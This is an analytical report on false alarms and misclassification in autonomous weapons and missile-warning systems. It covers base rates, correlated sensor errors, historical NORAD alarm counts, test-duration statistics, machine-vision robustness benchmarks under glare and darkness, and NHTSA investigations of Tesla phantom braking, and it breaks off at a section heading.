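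The threshold should depend on how much harm a missed missile would do compared with a false alarm. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless events for every missile. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 then adds 60 false alarms for each extra missile detected. Lowering it from 70 to 50 adds 1,000 for each extra missile, and lowering it from 50 to 30 adds nearly 17,000. Each step makes sense only if one missed missile would do more harm than that many false alarms.

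If each false alarm only wastes a burst of ammunition from a ship's gun, it might be reasonable to accept 1,000 of them to save the ship once. But if the weapon responds by firing at a crewed launcher, one false alarm may do as much harm as a missed missile, and even 60 is far too many. One sensor may therefore need a low threshold for sounding a siren and a much higher one for returning fire. An engineer can measure the curve, but someone with authority over the use of force has to judge how bad each error would be.

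### How often an alarm is true

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the probability that an attack is real once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

Over a long run of alarms, the probability that an alarm is true is the number of true alarms divided by the total number of alarms. For example, a sensor might face one real attack per 1,000 days, detect 99 per cent of attacks, and give one false alarm per 100 days. Over 1,000 days it would give, on average, 0.99 true alarms and 10 false ones. The probability that any one alarm is true would be 0.99 ÷ 10.99, or about 9 per cent.

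A 99 per cent detection rate means that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but people often take it to mean that an alarm is 99 per cent certain. The rate doesn't cover what happens when there is no attack, which is the case on most days. A machine-vision model's confidence score can mislead in the same way if it doesn't account for how rare attacks are.

A 9 per cent chance of a real attack may still justify some responses. Firing is worthwhile on average if the probability of an attack times the harm from ignoring it exceeds the probability of a false alarm times the harm from firing in error. At 9 per cent, ignoring a real attack has to be about ten times as harmful as firing in error. This is probably true for a gun firing over empty sea.

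The same arithmetic applies to misclassified objects. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering munition that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull doesn't specify how many of each there are, but if such munitions encountered ten armoured vehicles and 100 buses, they would attack about ten of each, so about half the attacks would hit buses.

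Trumbull's remedies change where and when the weapon flies, rather than the classifier. Keeping it 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park at night, reduces the number of buses it encounters. Flying it only at night also makes an error less harmful, because a bus is unlikely to have children in it then. A commander can often change the base rate (the share of real targets among the things the weapon encounters) much faster than an engineer can improve the software.

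### A second sensor, and what can fool both

The sensor with ten false alarms in 1,000 days can be paired with a second sensor that confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms. If the weapon acts only on confirmed alarms, the expected number of true alarms falls slightly, to 0.94, and the expected number of false ones falls to 0.1. About 90 per cent of confirmed alarms are then true.

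That result holds only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. In a common-cause failure, one condition causes errors in several supposedly independent sensors or checks at once. Sunset glint, for example, can cause false alarms in two infrared cameras on the same mast. Suppose that one false alarm in five has a common cause. Two of the ten false alarms will then appear on both sensors, and each of the other eight will still have a 1 per cent chance of being confirmed. That makes 2.08 confirmed false alarms, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is true falls to about 31 per cent.

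| Arrangement | True alarms in 1,000 days | False alarms in 1,000 days | Chance that an alarm is true | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.94 | 0.1 | 90% | 6% |
| Two sensors, one false alarm in five fools both | 0.94 | 2.08 | 31% | 6% |
| Three sensors, one false alarm in five fools all | 0.89 | 2.00 | 31% | 11% |

The third sensor removes almost no false alarms beyond those the second already catches, and it makes the system miss more real attacks. The money would be better spent on a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

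American missile warning relies on that idea, which the military calls dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars then track the missile itself. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), describe this in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* as a critical design feature for checking ambiguous data. The method has a good record in serious incidents. Forden counts four major false alarms in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia, and in three of them officers decided not to respond because satellites showed no attack. In the fourth, in 1983, the alarm came from a satellite, and it was too early for radar to check it.

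Sensors that work on different physical principles can still send their data through the same equipment. In June 1980, one faulty chip put false missile counts on screens at more than one American command post. The false counts all came through the same message-processing equipment, so the screens were not separate evidence of an attack, although they looked like it. Officers recognised the error within minutes, partly because the data arriving directly from the satellites and radars showed no missiles.

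Responding to a false alarm can make it look real. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes one side raising its readiness while it checks an alarm. The other side detects this and reacts, and its reaction seems to confirm the alarm. Among Altmann and Sauer's drones, this might take seconds. One swarm dodges a glint it has mistaken for a rocket, the opposing swarm moves in response, and a motion sensor detects what look like hostile manoeuvres. The sensor has measured the movement accurately, but the movement is not evidence that the glint was a rocket.

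Adding sensors can increase the number of false alarms. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that upgrading Russia's warning system or adding channels for sharing data would be more likely to increase the probability of an accident than to reduce it. One possible reason is the rule for combining reports. A second sensor removes false alarms if the system acts only when both sensors report an attack, but adds its own if the system acts when either one does. An assessor needs to know which rule applies and whether an operator can change it in a crisis.

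### What the 20,784 "false indications" were

*Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launching nuclear missiles on warning, reports that American early-warning systems generated 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, and that more than 5 per cent were serious enough to need a second look. It cites a 1986 issue of *The Defense Monitor*, published by the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington.

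The number very probably goes back to NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses warnings of missile attack. Marsh prints NORAD's yearly counts of the conferences that duty officers held about warning data, taken from an Air Force letter of February 1984:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
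| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The routine conferences alone would total 20,784 if 2,988 were held in 1984, a number in line with the previous four years. The 999 conferences on possible threats equal 5.6 per cent of the routine total before 1984, which fits the figure of "more than 5 per cent". The match is not certain without the 1984 figure, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

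If the match is right, "false indications of missile attack" poorly describes what NORAD counted. Hart and Goldwater explain that the routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Officers called some after a sensor detected a physical phenomenon, and others because somebody had moved or reconfigured a sensor, which might make it produce unusual data. Marsh writes that NORAD also recorded every real launch it detected, even one that intelligence had predicted. The Soviet Union was test-launching 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

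The 999 conferences on possible threats are a better measure of alarms that somebody had to take seriously. They averaged almost three a week and reached five a week in 1983. The six threat assessment conferences, which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are closest to what most people mean by a nuclear false alarm. None led to a missile attack conference, the final stage, which would have included the president.

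Marsh treats all six as false alarms. Hart and Goldwater give the causes of the four in 1979 and 1980. On 3 October 1979, a radar detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a launch. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise launched four real missiles, and the warning system produced an unusual projection of where one might land. By the definitions used here, that alarm was closer to a misclassification. The other two came from simulated data in a live computer and the faulty chip.

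The same warning system had about 2,500 alarms a year, 143, or fewer than one, depending on which stage is counted. A manufacturer could honestly quote any of these figures. For an autonomous weapon, the relevant figure is the count at the stage where the weapon acts without waiting for a person.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Conferences on possible threats rose sixfold in six years, and Marsh attributes the apparent increase in alarms to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980. NORAD had made repairs, but it had also changed its procedure so that an alarm the sensor site did not confirm would probably no longer lead to such a conference. Computer and communications faults are even harder to count. NORAD spokesmen thought they produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody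 had kept records before June 1980.

Marsh used the six conferences to estimate how often false alarms might lead to nuclear war. At roughly one a year, a policy of launching on a warning from one kind of sensor would put a president under pressure to launch almost every year. A policy that required warnings from both satellites and radar would fail only if two false alarms occurred within 27 minutes of each other. Marsh calculated that this would happen about once in 19,467 years, and treated that interval as a minimum because both alarms might come from the same kind of sensor.

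The long wait depends on satellites and radar producing false alarms independently. If one false alarm in 100 appeared on both, the average wait would shrink to 100 years. With one in five, as in the example above, it would be five years. Marsh's conclusion that two kinds of sensor are much safer than one is sound, but the number of years is of little use as an estimate for the real system unless we know how often one cause triggers false alarms in both.

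### How long a clean test has to be

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its weapon will fire in error less than once in 10,000 hours, and cites as evidence a 10,000-hour test with no errors. If errors occur at random and the true rate is exactly one per 10,000 hours, the weapon would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing that test by luck. If the test had to run for 30,000 hours without an error, the chance would fall to 5 per cent.

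If the true rate is one error per N hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/N), which falls to 5 per cent when T is about 3N. A team therefore needs about 3N hours without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per N hours. For the manufacturer's claim, that means nearly three and a half years of continuous running. One error during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7N hours, and two raise it to 6.3N. After a software update that affects how the weapon raises alarms, the team should start counting hours again, though it can recover some of the evidence by replaying recordings.

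Running 100 weapons side by side for 300 hours also gives 30,000 hours, but it covers only 12 or 13 days of weather and sun angles, all in one place.

The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble those in use. Suppose the weapon can err only when a low sun shines on the sea, and that these conditions made up 300 of the 30,000 test hours. A test without errors then shows only that the error rate in those conditions is below one per 100 hours. A commander who deploys the weapon on a west-facing coast every evening is relying on a bound 100 times weaker than the one in the brochure.

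Confirmation by a second sensor is harder to test than either sensor alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the second sensor confirms fewer than 1 per cent of false alarms, a team needs to observe about 300 false alarms, none of them confirmed. At one false alarm per 100 days, a single unit would take 82 years to produce that many. Almost nobody could therefore verify the confirmation rate, the most important number in the two-sensor example, from ordinary service. Engineers need deliberate tests, and recordings of known false signals on both sensors at once.

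Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, faced the same difficulty with events that had never happened, such as leaders launching missiles on a false alarm. They first treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then updated that assumption using the number of times the event could have happened but did not. For NORAD's six threat assessment conferences, none of which went further, this gives a 5 per cent chance that more than a third of such conferences would go further, so the six are only limited evidence that the risk is low.

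Barrett and colleagues point out that when they lowered the assumed number of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion, because fewer alarms also meant less evidence that people handle them well.

Even a well-supported error rate for one weapon has to be multiplied by the number in service. If 500 weapons each operate eight hours a day and fire in error once in 10,000 hours, the force will have an error every two and a half days on average. In a confrontation between two countries, the other side's errors count too, since either side can start the shooting. The errors may also come in clusters. A glint that one drone in a swarm misclassifies may be misclassified by its neighbours in the same second, because they carry the same software and their sensors point the same way.

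### Are wartime alarms different?

One attack in 1,000 days is a peacetime figure, and air-defence crews in a war may face attacks every day. Changing the first example to one attack a day gives 990 true alarms and 10 false ones in 1,000 days, so 99 per cent of alarms are true even without a second sensor. With one attack every ten days, the figure is still about 91 per cent. On these numbers, a crew under daily bombardment that waited to confirm every alarm could be killed before it responded.

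But war also adds smoke, flares, debris and friendly aircraft, so the false alarm rate would probably rise above one per 100 days. If it rose to one a day, only half the alarms would be true. Even if 99 per cent of alarms were true, there would still be ten false ones. They would be a smaller share of the total only because there are more attacks, and any of them could be a friendly aircraft.

Altmann and Sauer's example is set in a crisis, when everyone expects an attack that may not come. Suppose each side deploys 100 weapons with the single sensor from the first example, and the crisis lasts ten days. The 200 weapons would produce about 20 false alarms before either side fired. Adding a second sensor with independent errors would cut the expected number to 0.2. If whatever causes a false alarm in the first sensor also triggers the second sensor one time in five, about four false alarms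 would remain.

In calm times, the low base rate of attacks gives some protection, because leaders are unlikely to believe that an attack has come without a preceding crisis. Podvig calls this argument only partly correct, since a severe enough false alarm could change how leaders see the situation, and relations between states can deteriorate quickly. A crisis makes leaders more likely to believe an alarm, whether or not it has made an attack more likely.

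In a crisis, a state may also stop waiting for a second sensor to confirm an alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that both the United States and Russia would normally want satellite and radar evidence before launching, but would accept either one in a crisis to save time. The actual procedures are secret, and other analysts disagree about them. In the model, such crises are under way less than 0.2 per cent of the time but account for roughly half of the estimated risk of a mistaken launch. The estimate of the total risk is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent a year.

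## Test the machine vision in conditions it was not trained on

A false-alarm rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and for a weapon that recognises targets by machine vision, those conditions can change between noon and dusk. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) added simulated sun glint to a set of rescue images, and the false detections from one person-detector rose from 33 to 655 with no change to its software.

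### From an image to a label and a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A learned detector passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic, each combining neighbouring values from the layer before. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to whole parts such as a wheel or a turret. The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. The software then drops boxes that score below a threshold or mostly overlap a higher-scoring one.

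The model learns the rules in those layers from labelled examples. Engineers repeatedly run the examples through it, measure the error in its output, and slightly adjust millions of internal numbers to reduce that error. This strengthens any cue that works on the training images, even one unrelated to the object. If every photograph of an enemy launcher shows bare ground and every photograph of a lorry shows a road, the model can tell them apart by the ground alone. A test on held-back photographs from the same collection won't expose the problem, because they contain the same coincidence, but a test on photographs of lorries parked on bare ground can.

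The score can mislead too. Many classifiers turn an internal value z for each category into a score with this formula:

score for category k = e^(z of k) ÷ (sum of e^z over all categories)

A hypothetical model with three categories, missile, aircraft and bird, might give a flash of sunlight the values 2, 0 and −1, which convert to scores of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The model labels the flash a missile because the scores must add up to 100 per cent and there is no category for sunlight. Many real detectors have a "background" category, or score each category separately so that all the scores can be low. But they learn what background looks like from the same training images, so they may not recognise a kind of glint as background if those images did not include it.

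Confidence scores from different models aren't comparable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors of different design on the same wilderness photographs. The thresholds that best balanced missed people against false detections in clear images were 0.99 for Faster R-CNN, 0.65 for RT-DETR and 0.45 for YOLOv11. A standing order to fire only above 0.9 would therefore mean something different for each model, and its meaning would change again after an update.

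### What changes between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which people use the model. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, distinguish data drift from the broader model drift. In data drift, the battlefield stops resembling the training data as a war goes on. Model drift includes changes in the right answer, such as those caused by new uniforms or new legal definitions.

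The right fix depends on the kind of change. When winter comes, the old labels are still correct, and the team needs to add pictures of snow. When an army changes its uniforms or starts driving captured vehicles, some of the old labels become wrong, and training on more pictures labeled that way makes the model worse.

| Source of the shift | Example | Why a trial can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Low sun on wet ground | Crews prefer to fly trials at midday in good weather |
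| Season and terrain | Snow covers the outline of a vehicle | The trial lasts six weeks at one range |
| Sensor wear | A scratched window spreads sunlight across the image | Trial cameras are new and clean |
| New or damaged objects | A tank under an improvised metal cage, or a burnt-out one | Reference photographs show intact vehicles |
| Changed behaviour | Families leave a town in a line of cars that resembles a convoy | Nobody on a test range is fleeing |

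These shifts also combine, as when low sun shines through a scratched window onto snow. And an enemy can create a shift on purpose.

*Known Unknowns*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN's disarmament research institute, is about such data problems. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives hypothetical examples. A camera trained in the desert glare of a missile range might misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning, or an infrared system might mistake a cluster of hot radiators for people. If testing had shown that a camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers could watch for that error, but they would have no reason to watch for the radiator error if testing had not revealed it.

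### Glare, dust and darkness in the benchmarks

Researchers began measuring this systematically in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which added 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and other damage to ordinary photographs, each at five strengths. Others extended the method to object detection. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists later versions for driving, one with 27 kinds of degradation, and for infrared cameras. The infrared versions come from *WiSE-OD* (2025), which tests detectors under blur, noise, snow, frost and fog. Other tests use real pictures from unfamiliar sources. COCO-O, for example, contains the same kinds of everyday objects as the standard COCO detection test, shown in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade models.

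*AegisBench* applies the older method to drone images of people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used wilderness photographs taken from high up and staged rescue scenes filmed from lower down. They simulated nine conditions at three strengths each, and kept every threshold where it had been for clear images, since a crew in the air can't retune its software for each cloud. These are the shares of people detected in the rescue scenes at the strongest level of some conditions:

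| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Rain | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| Sun glint | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| Smoke | 30% | 32% | 39% |
| Dust | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table understates the harm from glint because it leaves out false alarms. In clear images, Faster R-CNN detected about 964 of the 1,097 people and made 33 false detections. With glint, it detected about 690 people and made 655 false detections, so nearly half of its detections were not people. Glint was the only one of the nine conditions that added many false detections.

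The simulated glare was severe. At its strongest level, it saturated about 19 per cent of the average image in a calibration sample, compared with about 1 per cent at the mildest. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not match these levels to real incidents, and none of their scenes shows the open sea. The figure of 655 is therefore good evidence that glare can make a detector report many false targets, but it is not an estimate of how often this would happen on a particular coast. A navy would need its own recordings to estimate that. The whole study ran on one consumer graphics card, so cost should not stop a navy from repeating it.

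The dark images had about 1/22 of the original light, which is closer to dim dusk than to full night. Lowering the thresholds would not have helped, because almost no correct detections remained at any threshold. YOLOv11 also detected only 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night photographs. Darkness explains only part of that failure, because the photographs showed artificially lit streets and the model had been trained on rescue scenes.

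Missed people are relevant to false alarms because a weapon might use the same kind of detector to check that nobody is near a target before it fires. If the detector misses people in the dark, the check comes back clear, as it would over an empty field.

An assessor also cannot infer how a detector will perform in one condition from how it performs in another. Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the images almost equally, but YOLOv11 detected 39 per cent of people in smoke and only 6 per cent in dust. At the strongest level of blur, the detectors found 33 to 48 per cent of people in the rescue scenes but almost nobody in the wilderness scenes. This was probably mainly because the simulated blur grew with the size of the whole picture while the people stayed about the same size in pixels. A test result for a distant target therefore needs to include the target's size in pixels.

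A single average would hide nearly all of this. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of tiny aerial targets in paired visible and infrared images, identifies this as the central lesson of earlier benchmarks. It applies seven kinds of disturbance to the visible image, the infrared image or both, so that an engineer can tell which camera caused an error.

Glare can also change a label without creating a new object. *FlareX* (2025) shows pictures in which lens flare hides a bicycle from a detector or makes the detector label it a motorcycle. These are a few illustrations, so they don't show how often these errors happen.

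Tests of indoor robots offer a better pattern for a weapons trial. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) sets out tests at three levels of glare in three places, each of which misleads the depth camera differently. In a corridor with a reflective floor, light bounces several times; at a glass wall with an automatic door, infrared goes straight through; and on glossy tiles under a window, sunlight saturates the sensor. The tests count false obstacles and the emergency stops the robot makes in ten metres, and the counterpart of a needless stop in a weapons trial is a false engagement.

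### How far larger models have closed the gap

The best evidence for larger models comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a big general-purpose vision model from Meta. The team left the model unchanged and trained only a small detector, with 100 million parameters, on its output. Together they set new records on COCO and on the unfamiliar pictures of COCO-O, where the lead was particularly clear. *DINOv3* also reports "effective robustness", which measures how much better a detector does on the unfamiliar pictures than its COCO score would predict. A large model can evidently cope with some shifts that its detector was not trained for.

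The images in COCO-O are very different from a warning sensor's data, though. A model that recognises a dog in a tattoo has learned something general about dogs, but a glint and a distant plume may each be a single bright pixel with no shape to recognise.

A large model also has to fit on the weapon. In *RT-DETR-World*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build a compact detector on top of an unchanged DINOv3. They train it with a language model's representations of written descriptions of objects and scenes, then remove the language model so that it does not slow the detector down in use. The finished detector accepts category names as text, including categories it was not trained to detect. This could help when a new vehicle appears at the front, but it would also let someone add a target category by typing its name, without testing the detector on any images of it.

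Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have had less testing on the images that weapons use. *ThermEval* (2026) points out that most evaluations use ordinary colour pictures, whereas a thermal image represents temperature. *IF-Bench* (2025) found that larger models consistently understood infrared images better. Letting the models reason at length improved their answers about heat but made them less accurate on fine detail. All of them struggled with fine detail either way, which matters because a target at long range appears as fine detail.

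*Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) gave 680 multiple-choice questions about infrared images to 11 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. On average, 36.9 per cent of the correct answers came with an explanation that the image did not support. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because two language models judged the explanations and a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Newer models may also do better. But if a model gives the right label for a wrong reason, its success in July is weaker evidence that it will succeed in November.

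Making a model more robust to one kind of difficulty can make it less robust to another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. Versions hardened against deliberate manipulation could be more vulnerable to naturally difficult images than the ordinary versions.

Larger models have clearly narrowed the gap for recognisable objects in ordinary pictures, but there is little evidence of a similar gain for small infrared targets in glare. *AegisBench* didn't include a detector built on DINOv3, and adding one to the comparison would take little effort and be worthwhile.

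### Phantom braking and crashes in glare

Cars with automated driving functions have the best public record of machine vision in an open environment, because drivers complain and regulators investigate. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to investigate "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Teslas. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency and Tesla together had 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of it. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

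NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it noted that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which suggests the switch may have contributed, but complaints also rose and fell with news coverage. After Tesla updated the software in early 2022, reports eventually dropped to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Some owners may have stopped complaining, but a fall that steep probably means the false alarms became much rarer.

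The other Tesla investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concerns vehicles that failed to detect what was in front of them. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, that happened with "Full Self-Driving" software engaged in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. The software includes a monitor that is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis was that a later update to the monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that such crashes are under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them all consistently.

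In March 2026 the agency moved the case to the next stage, which it estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. A weapons assessor could use NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, with few changes. In it, NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which the system detects an object and at which it classifies one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognise that it can't see properly, which conditions it can't recognise at all, and for all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of the answers.

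False braking also affects manufacturers other than Tesla. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) concerns Daimler lorries from 2017 to 2022, which were the subject of 32 reports of emergency braking triggered in error.

### Whether cars are a fair comparison for weapons

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* is by Cummings (2026), an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. It sorts driverless-car crashes in California in 2023 into four groups: 50 per cent "possible false detections", 33 per cent unexpected actions by others, 10 per cent missed detections and 7 per cent planning mistakes.

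The first figure is the least certain. In those crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind after it braked hard. Only about 30 per cent of crashes between human drivers are of that type, so something unusual is happening. But a driverless car that brakes abruptly for a real cyclist can also be hit from behind, and Cummings writes that the cause of the false detections is unknown. Half is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a measured rate. She also writes that NHTSA opened the phantom-braking investigation because of several deaths and serious injuries, but the agency's closing report records no crashes, injuries or deaths. Her statement that no known solution can prevent such false detections fits poorly with the fall in complaints, at least if "prevent" includes making them rare.

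More importantly, she claims that the industry had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, the two smallest groups, but discovered the two largest only once the cars were on real roads. This is a strong argument for physical test ranges, whether the share of false detections is 50 per cent or 25.

The comparison understates the risk with weapons in some ways. Most drivers who experienced phantom braking pressed the accelerator to correct it, but nobody can take back a shot. Roads have lanes and signs, and other road users mostly want to avoid a collision, while an enemy wants the weapon to fail. Tesla also had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road every day and owners who complained. Few weapons will ever be used for that many hours, and Cummings notes that militaries don't share their performance problems. An error that took 25,900 reports to describe could stay unexplained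 for the whole service life of a 500-drone force.

The comparison with self-driving cars is too harsh in one respect. A car in traffic must act at every moment, and even stopping can cause a crash, whereas a loitering munition can usually keep flying when its classification of a target is uncertain. A ship's defensive gun is more like the car, since holding fire may be fatal.

### Wider training data, simulation and cleaner images

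The obvious remedy is to train the model on the conditions in which it failed. Vinaykumar and Kamasani added copies of the training images darkened to the two milder levels, then tested the models at the darkest level, which was not in the training data. Detection rose from zero to 12 per cent for Faster R-CNN, 6 per cent for RT-DETR and 19 per cent for YOLOv11, a real improvement but still too low to be useful for a search.

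The retraining also changed detection rates in the 24 other simulated conditions. On average, Faster R-CNN's rate rose by 3.7 percentage points, YOLOv11's fell by 1.9 and RT-DETR's fell by 4.3. On the real night photographs, the retrained YOLOv11 detected 4 of the 759 people, up from 2 before retraining. So a team that retrains a model to handle glare has to repeat the tests for snow and dust, and has to include real images each time.

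Simulation is useful here because a team can cover every sun angle of the year in an afternoon and mix conditions that occur together in real trials only by luck. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) trains one detector on aerial images in each of six conditions (rain, snow, fog, dust, maple leaves and clear weather), then tests the detectors on 15 sets of increasingly mixed weather. Such tests find failures with little effort. A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence that the system works, because a simulator contains only the effects its programmers thought of. Cummings argues that nobody can bring a data-driven system to successful deployment by simulation alone, and the two extra people in the night photographs lend this some support.

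Some engineers try to remove the glare before the detector gets the image. This worked in the examples in *FlareX*. *PaniCar* (2025) tested four such methods on video of flashing emergency-vehicle lights and found that they were too slow and did not perform well enough for real-time driving. In a missile-warning system, the small, saturated bright spot that the filter removes may also be the missile's plume.

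### Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the labels with a score of 80 per cent should be correct. A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide the model's internal values by a constant before turning them into scores. Dividing by 2 changes the values for the flash of sunlight to 1, 0 and −0.5, and lowers the score for "missile" from 84 to 63 per cent.

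Calibration makes the confidence score more accurate, but it doesn't change the label "missile" or give the model any new information about the object. Engineers also choose the calibration constant using a set of test images, so it works for similar conditions but may be badly wrong in others.

A separate monitor can instead check whether an input is unfamiliar. One method compares the model's internal representation of the image with those of the training images and flags the image if none are similar. Another runs several separately trained models and checks whether they disagree. Neither would flag the lorry in the field if fields and lorries are both familiar and all the models learned the same coincidental association.

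Tesla's monitor is the most instructive real case because the company had a working product, a huge fleet and a strong incentive, yet the monitor still failed in ordinary glare and fog. Simpler instruments may handle known problems better. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring the ambient light on the aircraft and restricting the detector when it gets too dark. A similar check can work for glint, which is predictable from the sun's position, and neither check depends on the degraded image.

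Each monitor needs its own threshold. If a monitor is too sensitive, it will switch the weapon off during routine changes in light, such as every sunset, and someone will soon disable the monitor to stop the repeated shutdowns.

### What holding fire costs

Abstention means not classifying, or not acting, when the evidence is too weak. In a simple version, the weapon attacks only if the score is above a minimum. The invented figures below are for 1,000 objects that the software has labelled "armoured vehicle", 925 of them correctly. Coverage is the share of the 1,000 that the weapon still attacks.

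| Minimum score | Coverage | Wrong objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong | Armoured vehicles let go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75 | 7.5% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 95% | 51 | 5.4% | 26 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 26 | 3.1% | 101 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 331 |

The first increase in the threshold, to 0.60, avoids 24 wrong attacks and lets only 26 armoured vehicles go. The last increase avoids another 20 wrong attacks but lets another 230 armoured vehicles go. That may well be worth it if the objects wrongly attacked are buses, but if they are burnt-out tanks, a commander might reasonably stop at 0.60.

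The law gives some guidance on acceptable doubt but sets no numerical threshold. In the Lieber Institute's article on uncertainty, Trumbull explains that the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks when there is doubt about the legal status of a person or object, but that the law does not require absolute certainty. Commanders must make a reasonable, good-faith assessment from the information available. A written minimum score, supported by test results, would at least record how much doubt the commander accepted.

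Abstention relies on wrong labels getting lower scores than right ones, but distribution shift produces wrong labels with high scores. In clear weather, 6 of the 600 labels above 0.95 were wrong. If low sun raised that to 60, the weapon would still attack 600 objects, but one attack in ten would be wrong and nobody could tell from the scores. Testers therefore have to fill in the table again for glare, dust and each of the other conditions the weapon may meet, ideally with the monitor for unfamiliar inputs switched on.

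An assessor also has to ask what the weapon does after it does not engage a target. A drone can circle or fly home if it has the fuel, but a gun defending a ship has to leave the decision to the crew, who then have only a few seconds to make it.

### Combining different sensors

A second sensor helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. Machine vision can make those errors correlated even when the two cameras share no physical weakness. If one team trains an infrared model and a visible-light model on the same exercises with the same labels, both can learn the same coincidental pattern, and a mislabelled vehicle in the training set can cause errors in both.

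The visible and infrared images also have to line up. In *AVID* they are only roughly aligned and measure 320 by 256 pixels. A tiny target may cover only a few pixels, so a small misalignment can make the software compare the target in one image with empty background in the other. The software may then report that the sensors disagree when both are right.

Someone also has to decide how the system should respond when its detectors disagree. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* combines detectors that have different strengths, such as one for visible light and one for infrared, and uses learned error-detection rules to handle their conflicting outputs. For a weapon that attacks, the cautious rule is to hold fire unless both detectors agree. But glare on one camera will stop the weapon from working most often under this rule, so users will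 press to relax it.

### What is known from Ukraine, Libya and one sales demonstration

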